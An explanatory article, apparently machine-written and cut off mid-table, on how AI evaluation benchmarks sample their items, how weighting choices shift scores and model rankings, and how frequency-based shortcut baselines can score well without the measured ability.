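# How items are sampled for AI evaluation benchmarks, and which shortcuts the sampling lets succeed

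## The basic terms of item sampling

An AI evaluation benchmark is a collection of items (questions, prompts or tasks), each with a rule for scoring the response, that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. The published result is usually an average, such as the percentage of items the system passed. Safety benchmarks use the same format to measure conduct, for instance whether a chat assistant sends someone with signs of a stroke to a hospital. No benchmark covers every situation of interest. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chat assistants, and treats the contents of any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. How the designers draw that sample affects what the average means and whether a crude rule can score well without any of the conduct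 they wanted to measure.

Most of the vocabulary comes from survey statistics. This section introduces it through one example, a benchmark that tests whether an assistant handles medical requests safely.

### Items, populations and inclusion probabilities

An item is one question, prompt or task together with its scoring rule. In the medical benchmark, an item might be a parent's message asking how much paracetamol to give a six-week-old baby with a fever, plus a rule that a reply passes only if it tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby promptly. If the rule were laxer and any correct dose passed, the same message would measure something else.

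Benchmark designers also choose how much context to include in an item, and this choice can change the result a good deal. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected real ChatGPT histories from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and had another language model rate the safety of the health advice in them. The model rated 5,657 conversations twice, once on the conversation alone and once with what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without the history were rated high-risk with it. Advice to fast, for example, may suit a healthy adult but harm someone who mentioned an eating disorder a month ago, and evaluators cannot detect that failure with an item that leaves out the user's history.

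The target population is the full set of situations the score should describe. For the medical benchmark, this might be every health conversation the assistant's users will start in the coming year. Nobody can list those in advance, so designers work from a stand-in such as last month's logs. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's assistant into ten kinds of health request, plus two leftover categories. A little over 40 percent of the conversations were about general information, and nearly one in five were about people's own symptoms and conditions.

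Defining a population also requires choosing its unit, such as the conversation or the user. Depending on the country, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a high-risk reply in 20.6 to 26.3 percent of health conversations, but 51.6 to 61.7 percent of the users who asked about health had received at least one. Both figures can be right because the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of users.

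A sampling scheme is the rule by which designers draw items from the target population or its stand-in. A possible item's inclusion probability is the chance that it ends up in the benchmark. Suppose the log holds 40,000 conversations, of which 30,000 ask for general information and 10,000 ask about a condition the user has, and the benchmark has room for 400. If the designers draw at random from the whole log, every conversation has an inclusion probability of 1 in 100. If they draw 200 at random from each kind, the probability is 1 in 150 for a general question and 1 in 50 for a question about a condition.

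Uneven chances do no damage as long as the designers know them. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, build on what statisticians call a probability sample, in which every unit has a known chance of selection above zero. Evaluators can then correct the average by weighting each result with the inverse of its inclusion probability:

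$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the population, $S$ is the sample, $\pi_i$ is the inclusion probability of item $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the system passed item $i$ and 0 if it failed. If the inclusion probabilities are unknown, evaluators have to guess how the items were selected, and they cannot confirm the guess from the scored items alone.

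### The main sampling schemes

Proportional sampling draws each kind of item as often as it occurs in some source, such as real use. This makes the everyday failure rate easy to estimate, because the plain average needs no correction. However, it measures rare kinds poorly because it draws few of them. Microsoft AI's *Health Check*, the company's own account of the Copilot findings, reports that emotional wellbeing makes up 3.4 percent of health queries in the morning and daytime, so a proportional benchmark of 500 such queries would include about 17 about emotional wellbeing. A kind of request that makes up one in a thousand would be missing from about six in ten benchmarks of that size.

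"Proportional" also means little without a named source, because shares vary by time and setting. At night the share for emotional wellbeing rises to 5.2 percent. The differences between settings are larger. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment that gave patients a chatbot around clinic visits, symptom questions made up 66.7 percent of 1,192 messages, while the trade outlet TechTarget reports 10.9 percent for Copilot messages about symptoms that users said they had.

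Uniform sampling over kinds gives every kind of item the same chance of being selected, however common it is. With ten kinds of health request and 500 items, each kind gets 50, which makes the kinds easy to compare. The overall average is harder to interpret, because it describes a population in which people ask about insurance as often as about symptoms. The average also depends on how the designers divide requests into kinds. If they split symptom questions into those about adults and those about children, the weight of symptoms in the average rises from 10 to 18 percent, even though people ask the same questions as before.

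In stratified sampling, designers divide the population into groups, or strata, and draw a chosen number of items at random from each. The numbers can match the groups' shares of the population, be equal, or be larger for groups where a failure would do the most harm. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) describes a procedure for testing AI products in which a domain expert first names the characteristics that may change the system's behaviour, such as region or user profile. The testers then find each group's real share and draw items at random within that group.

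Training slides from Statistics Canada (2023) list two main gains from stratified sampling, which are more precise overall estimates for the same cost and a guarantee that every important group appears. But if the sample follows population shares, a group that makes up one percent of the population gets only five items out of 500, which is far too few to measure anything about that group. Designers can take more items from the group, provided that they weight the results afterwards. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) does this by weighting each stratum by its population share, regardless of how much of the labelling budget it used. Stratification can still hide differences that cut across the groups. For example, stratifying by topic will not reveal that replies get worse for older users.

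The 40,000 conversations show how much the scheme matters. Take an assistant that responds safely to 90 percent of general questions and 60 percent of questions about a condition. These are round numbers near the high-risk rates in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 7.9 to 11.9 percent for general information and 39.8 to 47.7 percent for conditions. (Those rates come from a language model's ratings, several versions of ChatGPT and a convenience sample of paid crowdworkers, so they serve only as illustration.) The assistant stays the same in all three lines:

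- Proportional, 300 general and 100 condition items: (270 + 60) / 400 = 82.5%
- Uniform over kinds, 200 and 200 items: (180 + 120) / 400 = 75%
- The uniform draw again, with inverse-probability weights: (180 × 150 + 120 × 50) / 40,000 = 82.5%

These are the scores to expect on average over many draws, so the gap of 7.5 points is not noise. For scale, *DISCO* (2026), a benchmark suite for systems that read documents, estimates that 500 items can detect a difference of 7 to 9 points between two systems. A reader who compares scores across benchmarks could therefore mistake the effect of a different sampling scheme for a difference between models. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) separates two design decisions, the mixture of conditions that the result should represent and the distribution from which evaluators draw.

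Adversarial selection keeps items because some model failed on them. For the medical benchmark, designers might run an older assistant on the logged conversations and keep only those it handled badly. This works well for finding weak spots and for keeping a benchmark hard when strong models pass nearly everything else, but the resulting sample doesn't show how often failures happen. Even a mild preference for failures distorts the average. If one reply in five is unsafe and unsafe replies are twice as likely to be selected, a third of the selected replies will be unsafe.

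Kawano and colleagues tested the effect of biased sampling on PRISM, a dataset in which users had rated every response they received from language models. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then computed average satisfaction as if the sample had been random. Adding more data did not remove the bias, but it narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong value, so nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value much less than 95 percent of the time.

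Adversarial selection usually picks items that a different model from the one being tested got wrong. A new assistant may score well simply because it fails on different items than the old one did. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count adversarial filtering among the methods for generating benchmarks automatically and find that such adaptive benchmarks largely lack theoretically grounded validation.

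Convenience sampling takes items from whatever source is at hand, such as an exam paper, a public forum or an earlier benchmark. It takes little effort and makes comparison with older results easy, but it hides whatever the original source selected for. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A language model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Using a medical licensing exam would cause a similar problem in the running example, because its questions supply the facts a candidate needs, while a frightened parent may leave out the baby's age.

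The names of these schemes are not standard, so anyone judging a benchmark has to check the procedure it actually used. *DISCO* uses "stratified" for a draw that preserves each category's proportion and "balanced" for equal numbers per category. Bean and colleagues also describe targeted sampling, in which designers define a task space and deliberately pick items from it, and criterion sampling, in which they select from a larger set by stated rules. Under both, some possible items may have no chance of selection, or an unknown chance.

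### Kinds, answers and pairings

In an item set, the kind of input, the correct answer, and the pairing of a cue with an answer can each be common or rare, independently of the others. For example, a set may contain many symptom questions but only a few whose correct answer is "go to an emergency department now". A cue is any feature of an item that a system could react to, such as a phrase, the length of the message or its layout. A cue may occur with a particular answer almost always or hardly ever.

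Designers may balance the kinds of items and the answers in a benchmark but still leave another feature correlated with the answer. For example, a benchmark might have 200 symptom items, spread equally over the parts of the body, with urgent care the right answer for 100 and home care for the other 100. The urgent items might come mostly from clinicians' case descriptions, which open with the patient's age, and the home-care items mostly from a forum where people seldom mention it. If 80 of the urgent items and 20 of the home-care items state an age, the rule "urgent if the message states an age, otherwise home care" gets 80 items right in each half, or 80 percent overall, with no medical knowledge. Giving the same answer every time would get only 50 percent, so checking the balance of answers would not reveal the shortcut.

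### Shortcuts and genuine safety behaviour

The age rule is a shortcut, meaning a rule that gets items right without the ability or disposition the benchmark is meant to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a network was trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned their positions. As long as the test pictures share the layout of the training pictures, the score can't show whether a network is using shape or position.

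Their definition covers rules that a trained network has learned. But when judging an item set, it helps to include rules that no existing system follows, because the aim is to find out which rules would score well on the items.

A shortcut baseline is the score that such a rule gets on the benchmark, which is 80 percent for the age rule. A score of 82 percent on the same items is therefore poor evidence that an assistant is competent. A frequency baseline is a shortcut baseline that uses only how often answers, cases or pairings occur. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 18,707 consumer health queries from six public benchmarks and counted 72.7 percent as low-risk. If someone turned those queries into a test of sorting requests by risk, a program that always answered "low risk" would score 72.7 percent.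 A constant policy is a system that gives the same response to every item, such as this program or an assistant that always refuses.

A shortcut can also combine frequencies and cues. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. It predicted reasonably well despite having learned little about pneumonia itself, but did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

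Genuine safety behaviour can then be defined as conduct that holds across the target population and does not depend on a cue or habit that helps only on the item set. This definition makes no claim about understanding or motives. It also allows an assistant to rely on cues that matter medically wherever they appear, such as crushing chest pain as a reason to urge a call to the emergency services. Whether a message states an age, by contrast, is a useful cue mainly because of where the designers found their items. Habits need the same check. An assistant that ends every reply with advice to see a doctor will pass many items that require a referral, but the same habit could be fatal after an overdose, when the user needs an ambulance.

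"Across the target population" requires more than a good average. The assistant in the arithmetic above scores 82.5 percent but still mishandles four in ten questions about a user's own condition. The phrase's meaning also depends on a population that somebody has to choose. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". A designer who has not said which situations matter has no basis for calling a habit safe or a cue irrelevant.

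## Deciding which situations the score should speak for

Before sampling any items, designers have to decide what the score is for. "Is this assistant safe?" could mean how often it gives dangerous replies in ordinary use, how well it handles all of medicine, whether it could ever make a catastrophic mistake, or whether it is safer than the assistant it would replace. These aims imply different target populations, and an item set that suits one can mislead someone who has another in mind.

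### Four aims and the populations they imply

To measure how often a behaviour occurs in use, designers take real traffic as the target population, with each kind of request weighted by how often people send it. Common requests then dominate the score, as they should, because they make up most of what users experience. Designers approximate this population with logs, sometimes by replaying real conversations. The result holds only for that traffic, because the mix of requests varies with the setting.

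A designer who wants to know how well the assistant covers a whole domain needs to sample from a list of the kinds of case in that domain, rather than from users' requests. A rare metabolic disease then counts as much as the common cold. Request logs don't contain such a list, so designers have to take one from a source such as a classification of diseases.

Sometimes the concern is whether a severe failure can occur at all. The population is then every situation that could arise, including those no user has produced yet, and how often each one arises doesn't matter. One confirmed case of the assistant talking a user with chest pain out of calling an ambulance is enough to show that the failure can occur. Ten thousand safe replies would not rule it out, because they only limit how common the failure can be among similar requests. Searching for failures, for instance by adversarial selection,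 therefore makes more sense here than sampling at random.

Choosing between two models also requires a population, which should be the requests that the chosen model would receive. Items that both models pass, or both fail, add nothing to the difference between them, and many benchmarks now consist largely of such items. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of work on evaluation and safety, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that they barely separate the top models. Designers are therefore tempted to keep only the items that do separate models, which makes a difference easier to detect but exaggerates its size. If two assistants behave identically on 95 percent of requests and differ by 40 points on the other 5 percent, the difference across all requests is 2 points, but a benchmark made only of that 5 percent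 would show 40.

### The score as a weighted mean

Apart from the search for a possible failure, all these aims lead to an average of the same form:

$$S = \sum_i w_i a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the share of attempts that the system passes on item or kind $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that item or kind. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Choosing a target population means choosing these weights. A situation the benchmark leaves out has zero weight, however much it matters.

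With $K$ kinds, proportional sampling gives kind $k$ its share of real use, $p_k$, while uniform sampling gives every kind the weight $1/K$. Write $\bar{a}$ for the plain average of the pass rates over the kinds. The gap between the two scores is then

$$S_{\text{prop}} - S_{\text{unif}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)a_k = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)\left(a_k - \bar{a}\right) = K \,\mathrm{Cov}(p, a)$$

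The second step holds because the differences $p_k - 1/K$ add up to zero, so subtracting the same number from every $a_k$ does not change the sum. The last step holds because $1/K$ is the average of the $p_k$ and the covariance is the average, over the $K$ kinds, of the product of the two deviations. The sum is therefore $K$ times the covariance.

We can check this with the 40,000 health conversations from the previous section. The shares are 75 and 25 percent and the pass rates are 90 and 60 percent, so the covariance is 0.0375. Twice that is 0.075, which matches the earlier gap of 7.5 points.

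The sign of the covariance depends on the system. A proportional sample gives a higher score than a uniform one if the system does better on common kinds, and a lower score if it does better on rare kinds. If the system's accuracy has no linear relation to frequency, the two scores agree, and the designers could use either sample. They can rarely know in advance whether this holds, and the covariances of two systems in the same comparison may differ in size or even in sign.

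### When the weights reverse a ranking

Suppose model A passes 95 percent of items of common kinds and 40 percent of items of rare kinds, while model B passes 90 percent and 60 percent. Common kinds make up 90 percent of traffic but only 1 percent of all kinds.

| Population | Weight of common kinds | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 90% | 89.5 | 87.0 |
| Every kind counted once | 1% | 40.6 | 60.3 |
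| Equal strata, half common and half rare | 50% | 67.5 | 75.0 |

Model A leads by 2.5 points in real use, and B leads by almost 20 when every kind of request counts once. All three rows use the same four pass rates and differ only in how they weight them. A's accuracy depends more on how common a kind of request is, so A loses 49 points between the first row and the second, while B loses 27. The third row weights the strata equally, which describes a population in which half of all requests are of rare kinds. That matches neither the traffic nor the list of kinds, so the row deserves some suspicion, especially because equal weights look neutral.

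A designer who is unsure of the weights can calculate the weight at which the ranking changes. If $w$ is the weight of common kinds, A's lead in points is $25w - 20$, which is zero at $w = 0.8$. A leads whether common requests make up 88 or 93 percent of the traffic, so the designer doesn't need the exact figure. But if the plausible range runs from 70 to 90 percent, the designer can't tell from the benchmark which model is better in use. A ranking holds under every choice of weights only if one model does at least as well as the other on every kind.

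Frequency alone is also a poor guide when some failures are much worse than others. Expected harm per request takes severity into account:

$$H = \sum_k p_k f_k s_k$$

Here $f_k = 1 - a_k$ is the failure rate on kind $k$, and $s_k$ is the average harm per failure. Suppose a failure on a common kind causes 1 unit of harm and a failure on a rare kind $s$ units. With the traffic above, A's expected harm is $0.045 + 0.06s$ and B's is $0.09 + 0.04s$. If rare failures are more than 2.25 times as harmful as common ones, B is the safer model in real use, although A passes more often. That is a reason to draw extra items of the rare kinds and reweight afterwards.

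*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same product of failure rate, prevalence and severity, and applies it to copyright. It starts from GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6 percent failure rate on copyright requests that use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. It multiplies this rate by the share of real queries that contain a jailbreak, the share of infringements that lead to litigation, the yearly queries on a platform with about a thousand daily users, and typical damages. The result is on the order of $10,000 a year. The estimate is deliberately rough. For lack of a better figure, it uses the share of queries that contain any jailbreak attempt as the share that contain one about copyright. Replacing typical damages with a high but plausible figure makes the total about ninety times as large, so the uncertainty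 about severity matters far more here than a modest change in the benchmark score.

Yu and colleagues' demonstration benchmark covers teenagers' mental health. In its scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the standard for a good reply in 12.5 percent of cases. Yet Yu and colleagues estimate about 14 times as much potential harm from gpt-5.6-sol, mainly because they assume that its platform reaches 59 percent of the relevant teenagers and claude-sonnet-5's reaches 3 percent. That estimate would help a health authority decide where to intervene first, but it wouldn't help a parent choose between the two assistants, because it reflects how many people use each one more than how well each one replies.

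### How accuracy varies with frequency

Research on factual knowledge offers the most direct evidence on whether systems do better on common kinds. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) built an early benchmark, *Head-to-Tail*, to test this. They considered two target populations, the facts users are interested in and all the facts in the world counted equally, and found that no existing benchmark represented either. The companies behind the major language models and search engines did not publish their query logs, and even the largest databases of facts had little about obscure subjects.

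Sun and colleagues' solution was to sample by popularity. For each type of entity, they sorted the entries by a measure of popularity, such as the number of votes on the film site IMDb for films. They then cut the list into three buckets, called the head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. For films, the head contained 767 entries, the torso 4,113, and the tail the other 7.5 million, or 99.94 percent. They drew entities at random from each bucket and wrote equal numbers of questions for the three, 18,171 in all.

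GPT-4, the most accurate of the 16 models tested, answered 59.3 percent of the film questions correctly in the head, 55.0 percent in the torso and 10.9 percent in the tail. With equal numbers of questions from each bucket, its score was 41.7 percent. If every entity had counted equally, it would have been about 11 percent. Because each bucket has a third of the total popularity, the 41.7 percent is much closer to a score that weights entities by popularity than to one that weights them equally. The match isn't exact, because every entity within a bucket had the same chance of being drawn, so the most famous film counted no more than one that barely made the head. Popularity was also measured by votes on a film site, which only approximate what people ask a chatbot.

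The pattern depends on what counts as a failure. Sun and colleagues let the models answer "unsure". Across all subjects, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 40.3 percent in the head to 19.0 percent in the tail, but its rate of wrong answers also fell, from 23.3 to 15.9 percent, because it declined to answer more often. For Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the rate of wrong answers rose from 30.3 percent in the head to 38.6 percent in the tail. For a designer who worries about confident falsehoods rather than gaps in knowledge, giving more weight to obscure subjects therefore makes GPT-4 look better and Llama 2 look worse.

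These models are now old, and the questions about obscure entities might also have been harder in other ways. *COMPARISONQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this second problem by asking the same multiple-choice question about a common entity and a rare one of the same type, such as two universities. It contains more than 283,000 automatically generated pairs, and three experts judged 95.5 percent of a sample of 200 to be sound. When the models received no worked examples, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.9 percent on the common entities to 85.8 percent on the rare ones. Every other model in the paper also did worse on the rare entities. Popularity therefore seems to matter even when the wording of the question stays the same, at least when popularity is measured by the number of links an entity has in a database.

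Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, describe software that collects entities from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, measures their popularity and draws a sample with whatever popularity mix the designer specifies. They used it to pick 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, asked three language models to write about each one, and checked the statements against Wikipedia. Of the rivers that have an English Wikipedia page, 81, or 0.2 percent, receive a third of the page views. Wikipedia supported 74 percent of GPT-5's statements about the most popular group of rivers, 63 percent for the middle group and 50 percent for the least popular. For a small Llama model, the figures were 58, 42 and 25 percent.

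Braslavski and colleagues took about 72 percent of their rivers from the least popular group, and GPT-5 scored 55 percent overall while Llama scored 31 percent. Weighting the three groups equally, in line with page views, would raise these totals to 62 and 42 percent. GPT-5 leads under both mixes because it did better in all three groups.

The same work shows how much of a population the list used for sampling can leave out. Wikidata lists more than 400,000 rivers, but fewer than a tenth have a page on English Wikipedia, and Braslavski and colleagues also removed pages too short to check statements against. Most recorded rivers therefore could not be selected, and even the "least popular" group contains only rivers that somebody had cared enough about to describe. The choice of popularity measure matters too. Page views on the English and Chinese Wikipedias had a correlation of 0.62 for rivers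 but only 0.16 for natural disasters, so a disaster that is common knowledge for one group of users may be obscure to another.

The relation between popularity and performance is not the same for every model. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to state everything they knew about an entity. They measured precision, the share of a model's statements that reference texts supported, and recall, the share of the facts in those texts that the model mentioned. For a comparison by popularity they drew 200 entities from each of three groups, using the number of statements in Wikidata as the measure. They call the effect "model-dependent":

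- DeepSeek V3.2 did better on popular entities in both respects. Precision rose from 37 to 48 percent between the least and the most popular group, and recall from 35 to 47 percent.
- GPT-5.4 mentioned more of the facts about popular entities, with recall rising from 34 to 47 percent, but its precision fell from 69 to 62 percent.
- Llama 4 Scout mentioned about 9 percent of the facts in every group, and its precision hardly changed.

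The covariance between popularity and precision was positive for one model, negative for another and close to zero for the third. The decline for GPT-5.4 is not firm evidence, because it is only 7 points, with 500 statements per group. The prompt also told the models that they might know only a few facts about less popular subjects, which may have made them more selective there. Still, a designer can't assume that rare cases are always harder.

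Safety data can show the opposite of the usual pattern for facts. Yu and colleagues combined the results of AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests, with the share of each category in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. These are their figures for two older models, with averages worked out from them in the last two rows:

| Category | Share of real queries | Refusals, Claude 3 Opus | Refusals, Llama 3 8B |
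|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 91.0% | 82.2% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 82.8% | 79.3% |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 68.8% | 80.2% |
| Average, equal weights | | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Average, weighted by share of queries | | 71.1% | 80.2% |

Claude 3 Opus refused most reliably in the rarest category and least reliably in the most common one. Weighting the categories equally therefore overstates how reliably it refuses in real use, and weighting them by real use puts it behind Llama. Yu and colleagues write that their adjustment preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, where the same factor multiplies both models' failure rates, but not for the total.

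The reversal shows that the choice of weights can matter with real figures, but it does not show which model was safer. Sexual content dominates the weighted average, and failures there may do much less harm than failures on self-harm. The average does not account for that difference. Yu and colleagues also warn that WildChat is subject to sampling bias. Its sexual requests may be milder than those in the benchmark, and a model that answers a mild request has not necessarily failed.

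### How designers have chosen in practice

Most published benchmarks give little basis for assigning weights. The widest evidence comes from Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, which also recorded how the designers selected their items. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model then screened out clearly unsuitable papers, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 and kept 445.

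The decimals in the review's percentages make them look more exact than they are. One expert classified each paper, and a second reader independently reviewed only 46 of them. Agreement between the two averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean the two gave the same answer about 76 percent of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at one of these conferences.

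| Sampling method | Used at all | Only method used |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

Bean and colleagues report in their results that 12.3 percent of benchmarks used only convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" combined it with other methods, for a total of 39.3 percent. In their recommendations, they give the total as 27.0 percent. The table uses 39.3 percent because it fits better with the other numbers. With a total of 27.0 percent, the shares could add up only if at least 3 percent of the benchmarks had used none of the four methods. The 17.1 percent for random sampling is also defined slightly more broadly in the recommendations, as random or stratified sampling.

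Only about one benchmark in six involved any random draw from a defined set of possible items. For most of the others, the probability of including each item is unknown, so the average describes only the items in the benchmark, and applying it to other situations requires a further argument. Targeted sampling is still a reasonable way to look for a severe failure or to make sure that a domain's main topics appear. But it is a mistake to present the average of such a set as a failure rate in use.

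Safety benchmarks also give whole classes of risk a weight of zero. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well people understand the risks and whether safety testers are looking for those risks. Of these, 170 test documented failures with predefined tests, such as a fixed list of known jailbreaks. Another 33 look for new forms of risks that researchers already expect, for instance by automatically generating variations on an attack. Only 5 cover problems that other fields have documented but safety testing tends to overlook, such as the drop in performance on data unlike a system's training data. The last 2 explore behaviour that nobody had predicted.

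Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative rather than precise, and the smallest group is partly a product of the definition, since designers can hardly write items for a failure that nobody has imagined. These caveats account less well for the concentration on documented failures. Testing for documented failures is suited to checking whether a known problem has gone, but it is a weak basis for saying that a severe failure can't occur. Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 rely on isolated exchanges in which the model replies once, so failures that develop over a long conversation also have zero weight in their scores.

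Few of these benchmarks support an estimate of expected harm either. Pass-or-fail proportions are the main or only measure in 166 of them. Just 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Readers who want to apply their own weights need results for each kind of item and a statement of which situations the designers left out. According to Yu and colleagues, only 72 of the 210 benchmarks explicitly describe their blind spots.

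## Working out what a frequency baseline would score

Once designers have chosen a population and its weights, they can calculate what a rule that requires no relevant ability would score. The calculation uses only the correct answers and how often each kind of item occurs, so they can do it before running any model. Discovering a frequency baseline of 85 percent at this stage is much cheaper than discovering it after paying experts to write the items.

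### Constant answers and one-feature rules

The simplest rule gives the same answer every time. Write $P(y)$ for the weighted share of items whose correct answer is $y$. The best constant answer is the commonest one, and it scores

$$B_{\text{const}} = \max_y P(y)$$

The program described earlier, which answers "low risk" to every health query, follows a rule of this kind. So does a program that always refuses, on a benchmark where refusing is usually right.

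A slightly better rule looks at one feature of the item, $v$, such as its topic or its source. For each value of the feature, it gives the answer that is most common among items with that value:

$$B_v = \sum_v P(v)\,\max_y P(y \mid v)$$

In the earlier example of 200 symptom items, where $v$ records whether a message states the patient's age, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is the age rule's score. A one-feature rule scores at least as high as the best constant answer on the items used to build the rule, because it could give that answer for every value of the feature.

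The formula gives too high a score when a feature has many values. If $v$ is the item's serial number, it gives 100 percent. A milder case has 200 yes-or-no items with random answers and a meaningless feature with 100 values, each shared by two items. Half the time the two answers agree and the rule gets both items right. Otherwise it gets one right. The formula therefore gives 75 percent on average, although the rule would get only 50 percent on new items. Designers can avoid this by building the rule on half of the items and scoring it on the other half, using the most common answer overall for any value not seen in the first half.

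Researchers in word-sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a given sentence, have used a baseline of this kind for decades. For example, "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. The most-frequent-sense baseline ignores the sentence and always picks the word's most common meaning in a collection of hand-labelled text. It is the one-feature rule with the word itself as $v$. Most words have one dominant meaning, so the baseline is strong on ordinary text, and for many years systems that used the sentence beat it only by small margins, if at all. If the designers instead sampled equally many sentences for each meaning of a word, the baseline's accuracy would fall to 50 percent for words with two meanings and 25 percent for words with four.

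### A lookup table for common cases

A system can also score well by having the right answers to common cases and nothing else. Suppose a population contains 10,000 kinds of request, each with a single correct answer, and that a kind's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second most common kind then occurs half as often as the most common, and the hundredth occurs a hundredth as often. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern, which is known as Zipf's law. Under proportional sampling, a table with the answers to the 100 commonest kinds scores

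$$B = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} 1/k}{\sum_{k=1}^{10{,}000} 1/k} = \frac{5.187}{9.788} \approx 0.53$$

Under uniform sampling over kinds, the frequency baseline scores 100 / 10,000, or 1 percent. On a benchmark of 500 items, it would get about 5 right, compared with about 265 if kinds were sampled in proportion to their frequency.

| Kinds in the table | Score, proportional sampling | Score, uniform sampling |
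|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 53% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 10% |

If the items are multiple-choice with four options, guessing at random on every kind not in the table raises the score of a 100-entry table to 65 percent under proportional sampling and 26 percent under uniform sampling. A system that can work out the answer to 60 percent of the items of every kind, however rare, scores 60 percent under both schemes. The table with guessing therefore scores 5 points higher than this system on a proportional benchmark and 34 points lower on a uniform one.

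The table does this well only because the most common requests make up so much of the total. If frequency were inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, the same 100 entries would cover 9 percent of requests, and if it were inversely proportional to the square of the rank, they would cover more than 99 percent.

The kind of item also has to predict the answer. In many medical cases it doesn't. For example, the right advice about a headache depends on how suddenly it began. If the most common answer is right for only 70 percent of the items of each kind, the table's score drops from 53 to 37 percent.

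In multiple-choice tests, a frequency baseline's score depends heavily on how the designers choose the wrong options. Suppose each item offers two of the 10,000 kinds and asks which one a user requested, with the right option drawn from real requests. If the designers draw the wrong option at random from the list of kinds, a rule that always picks the more common kind would be right about 90 percent of the time, because most kinds on the list are rare. If they draw the wrong option from real requests too, the same rule would be right half the time.

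### Remembered pairs in link prediction

This problem arose with real data in research on dynamic link prediction, the task of predicting which two members of a network will interact next, such as which employee will email which colleague. Evaluators usually mix real interactions with an equal number of invented ones, called negatives, and check whether a model can tell them apart. To make a random negative, they keep the sender and time of a real interaction and replace the recipient with a random member of the network.

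Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction*, noticed that many pairs of nodes interact repeatedly. They built EdgeBank, a baseline with no trained parameters that stores the pairs that have already interacted and predicts that they will interact again. One version keeps every pair, and the other keeps only pairs from a recent window as long as the test period.

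They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a method gives a real interaction a higher score than a negative, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. EdgeBank's AUC can be calculated without running anything. Let $h$ be the share of real interactions whose pair is in the store and $f$ the share of negatives whose pair is in the store. EdgeBank ranks the two correctly when only the real pair is stored, and it ties when both or neither are:

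$$\text{AUC} = h(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[hf + (1-h)(1-f)\big] = \frac{1 + h - f}{2}$$

In a large, sparse network, almost no random pairs have interacted before, so $f$ is close to 0. If 80 percent of real interactions are repeats, EdgeBank scores about 0.9.

Poursafaei and colleagues also tested methods on historical negatives, which are pairs that interacted during the training period but not at the moment being tested. A method then has to predict when a known pair will interact again. If every negative is in the store, $f$ is 1 and EdgeBank with unlimited memory can score at most 0.5.

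They compared EdgeBank with five learned models on 13 datasets. Each cell in the table below gives the AUC with random negatives, then with historical negatives. The averages are calculated from the published scores and exclude a flight dataset because the paper's tables give conflicting values for one of its scores.

| Method | Wikipedia edits | Enron emails | LastFM listening | UN trade | Average of 12 datasets |
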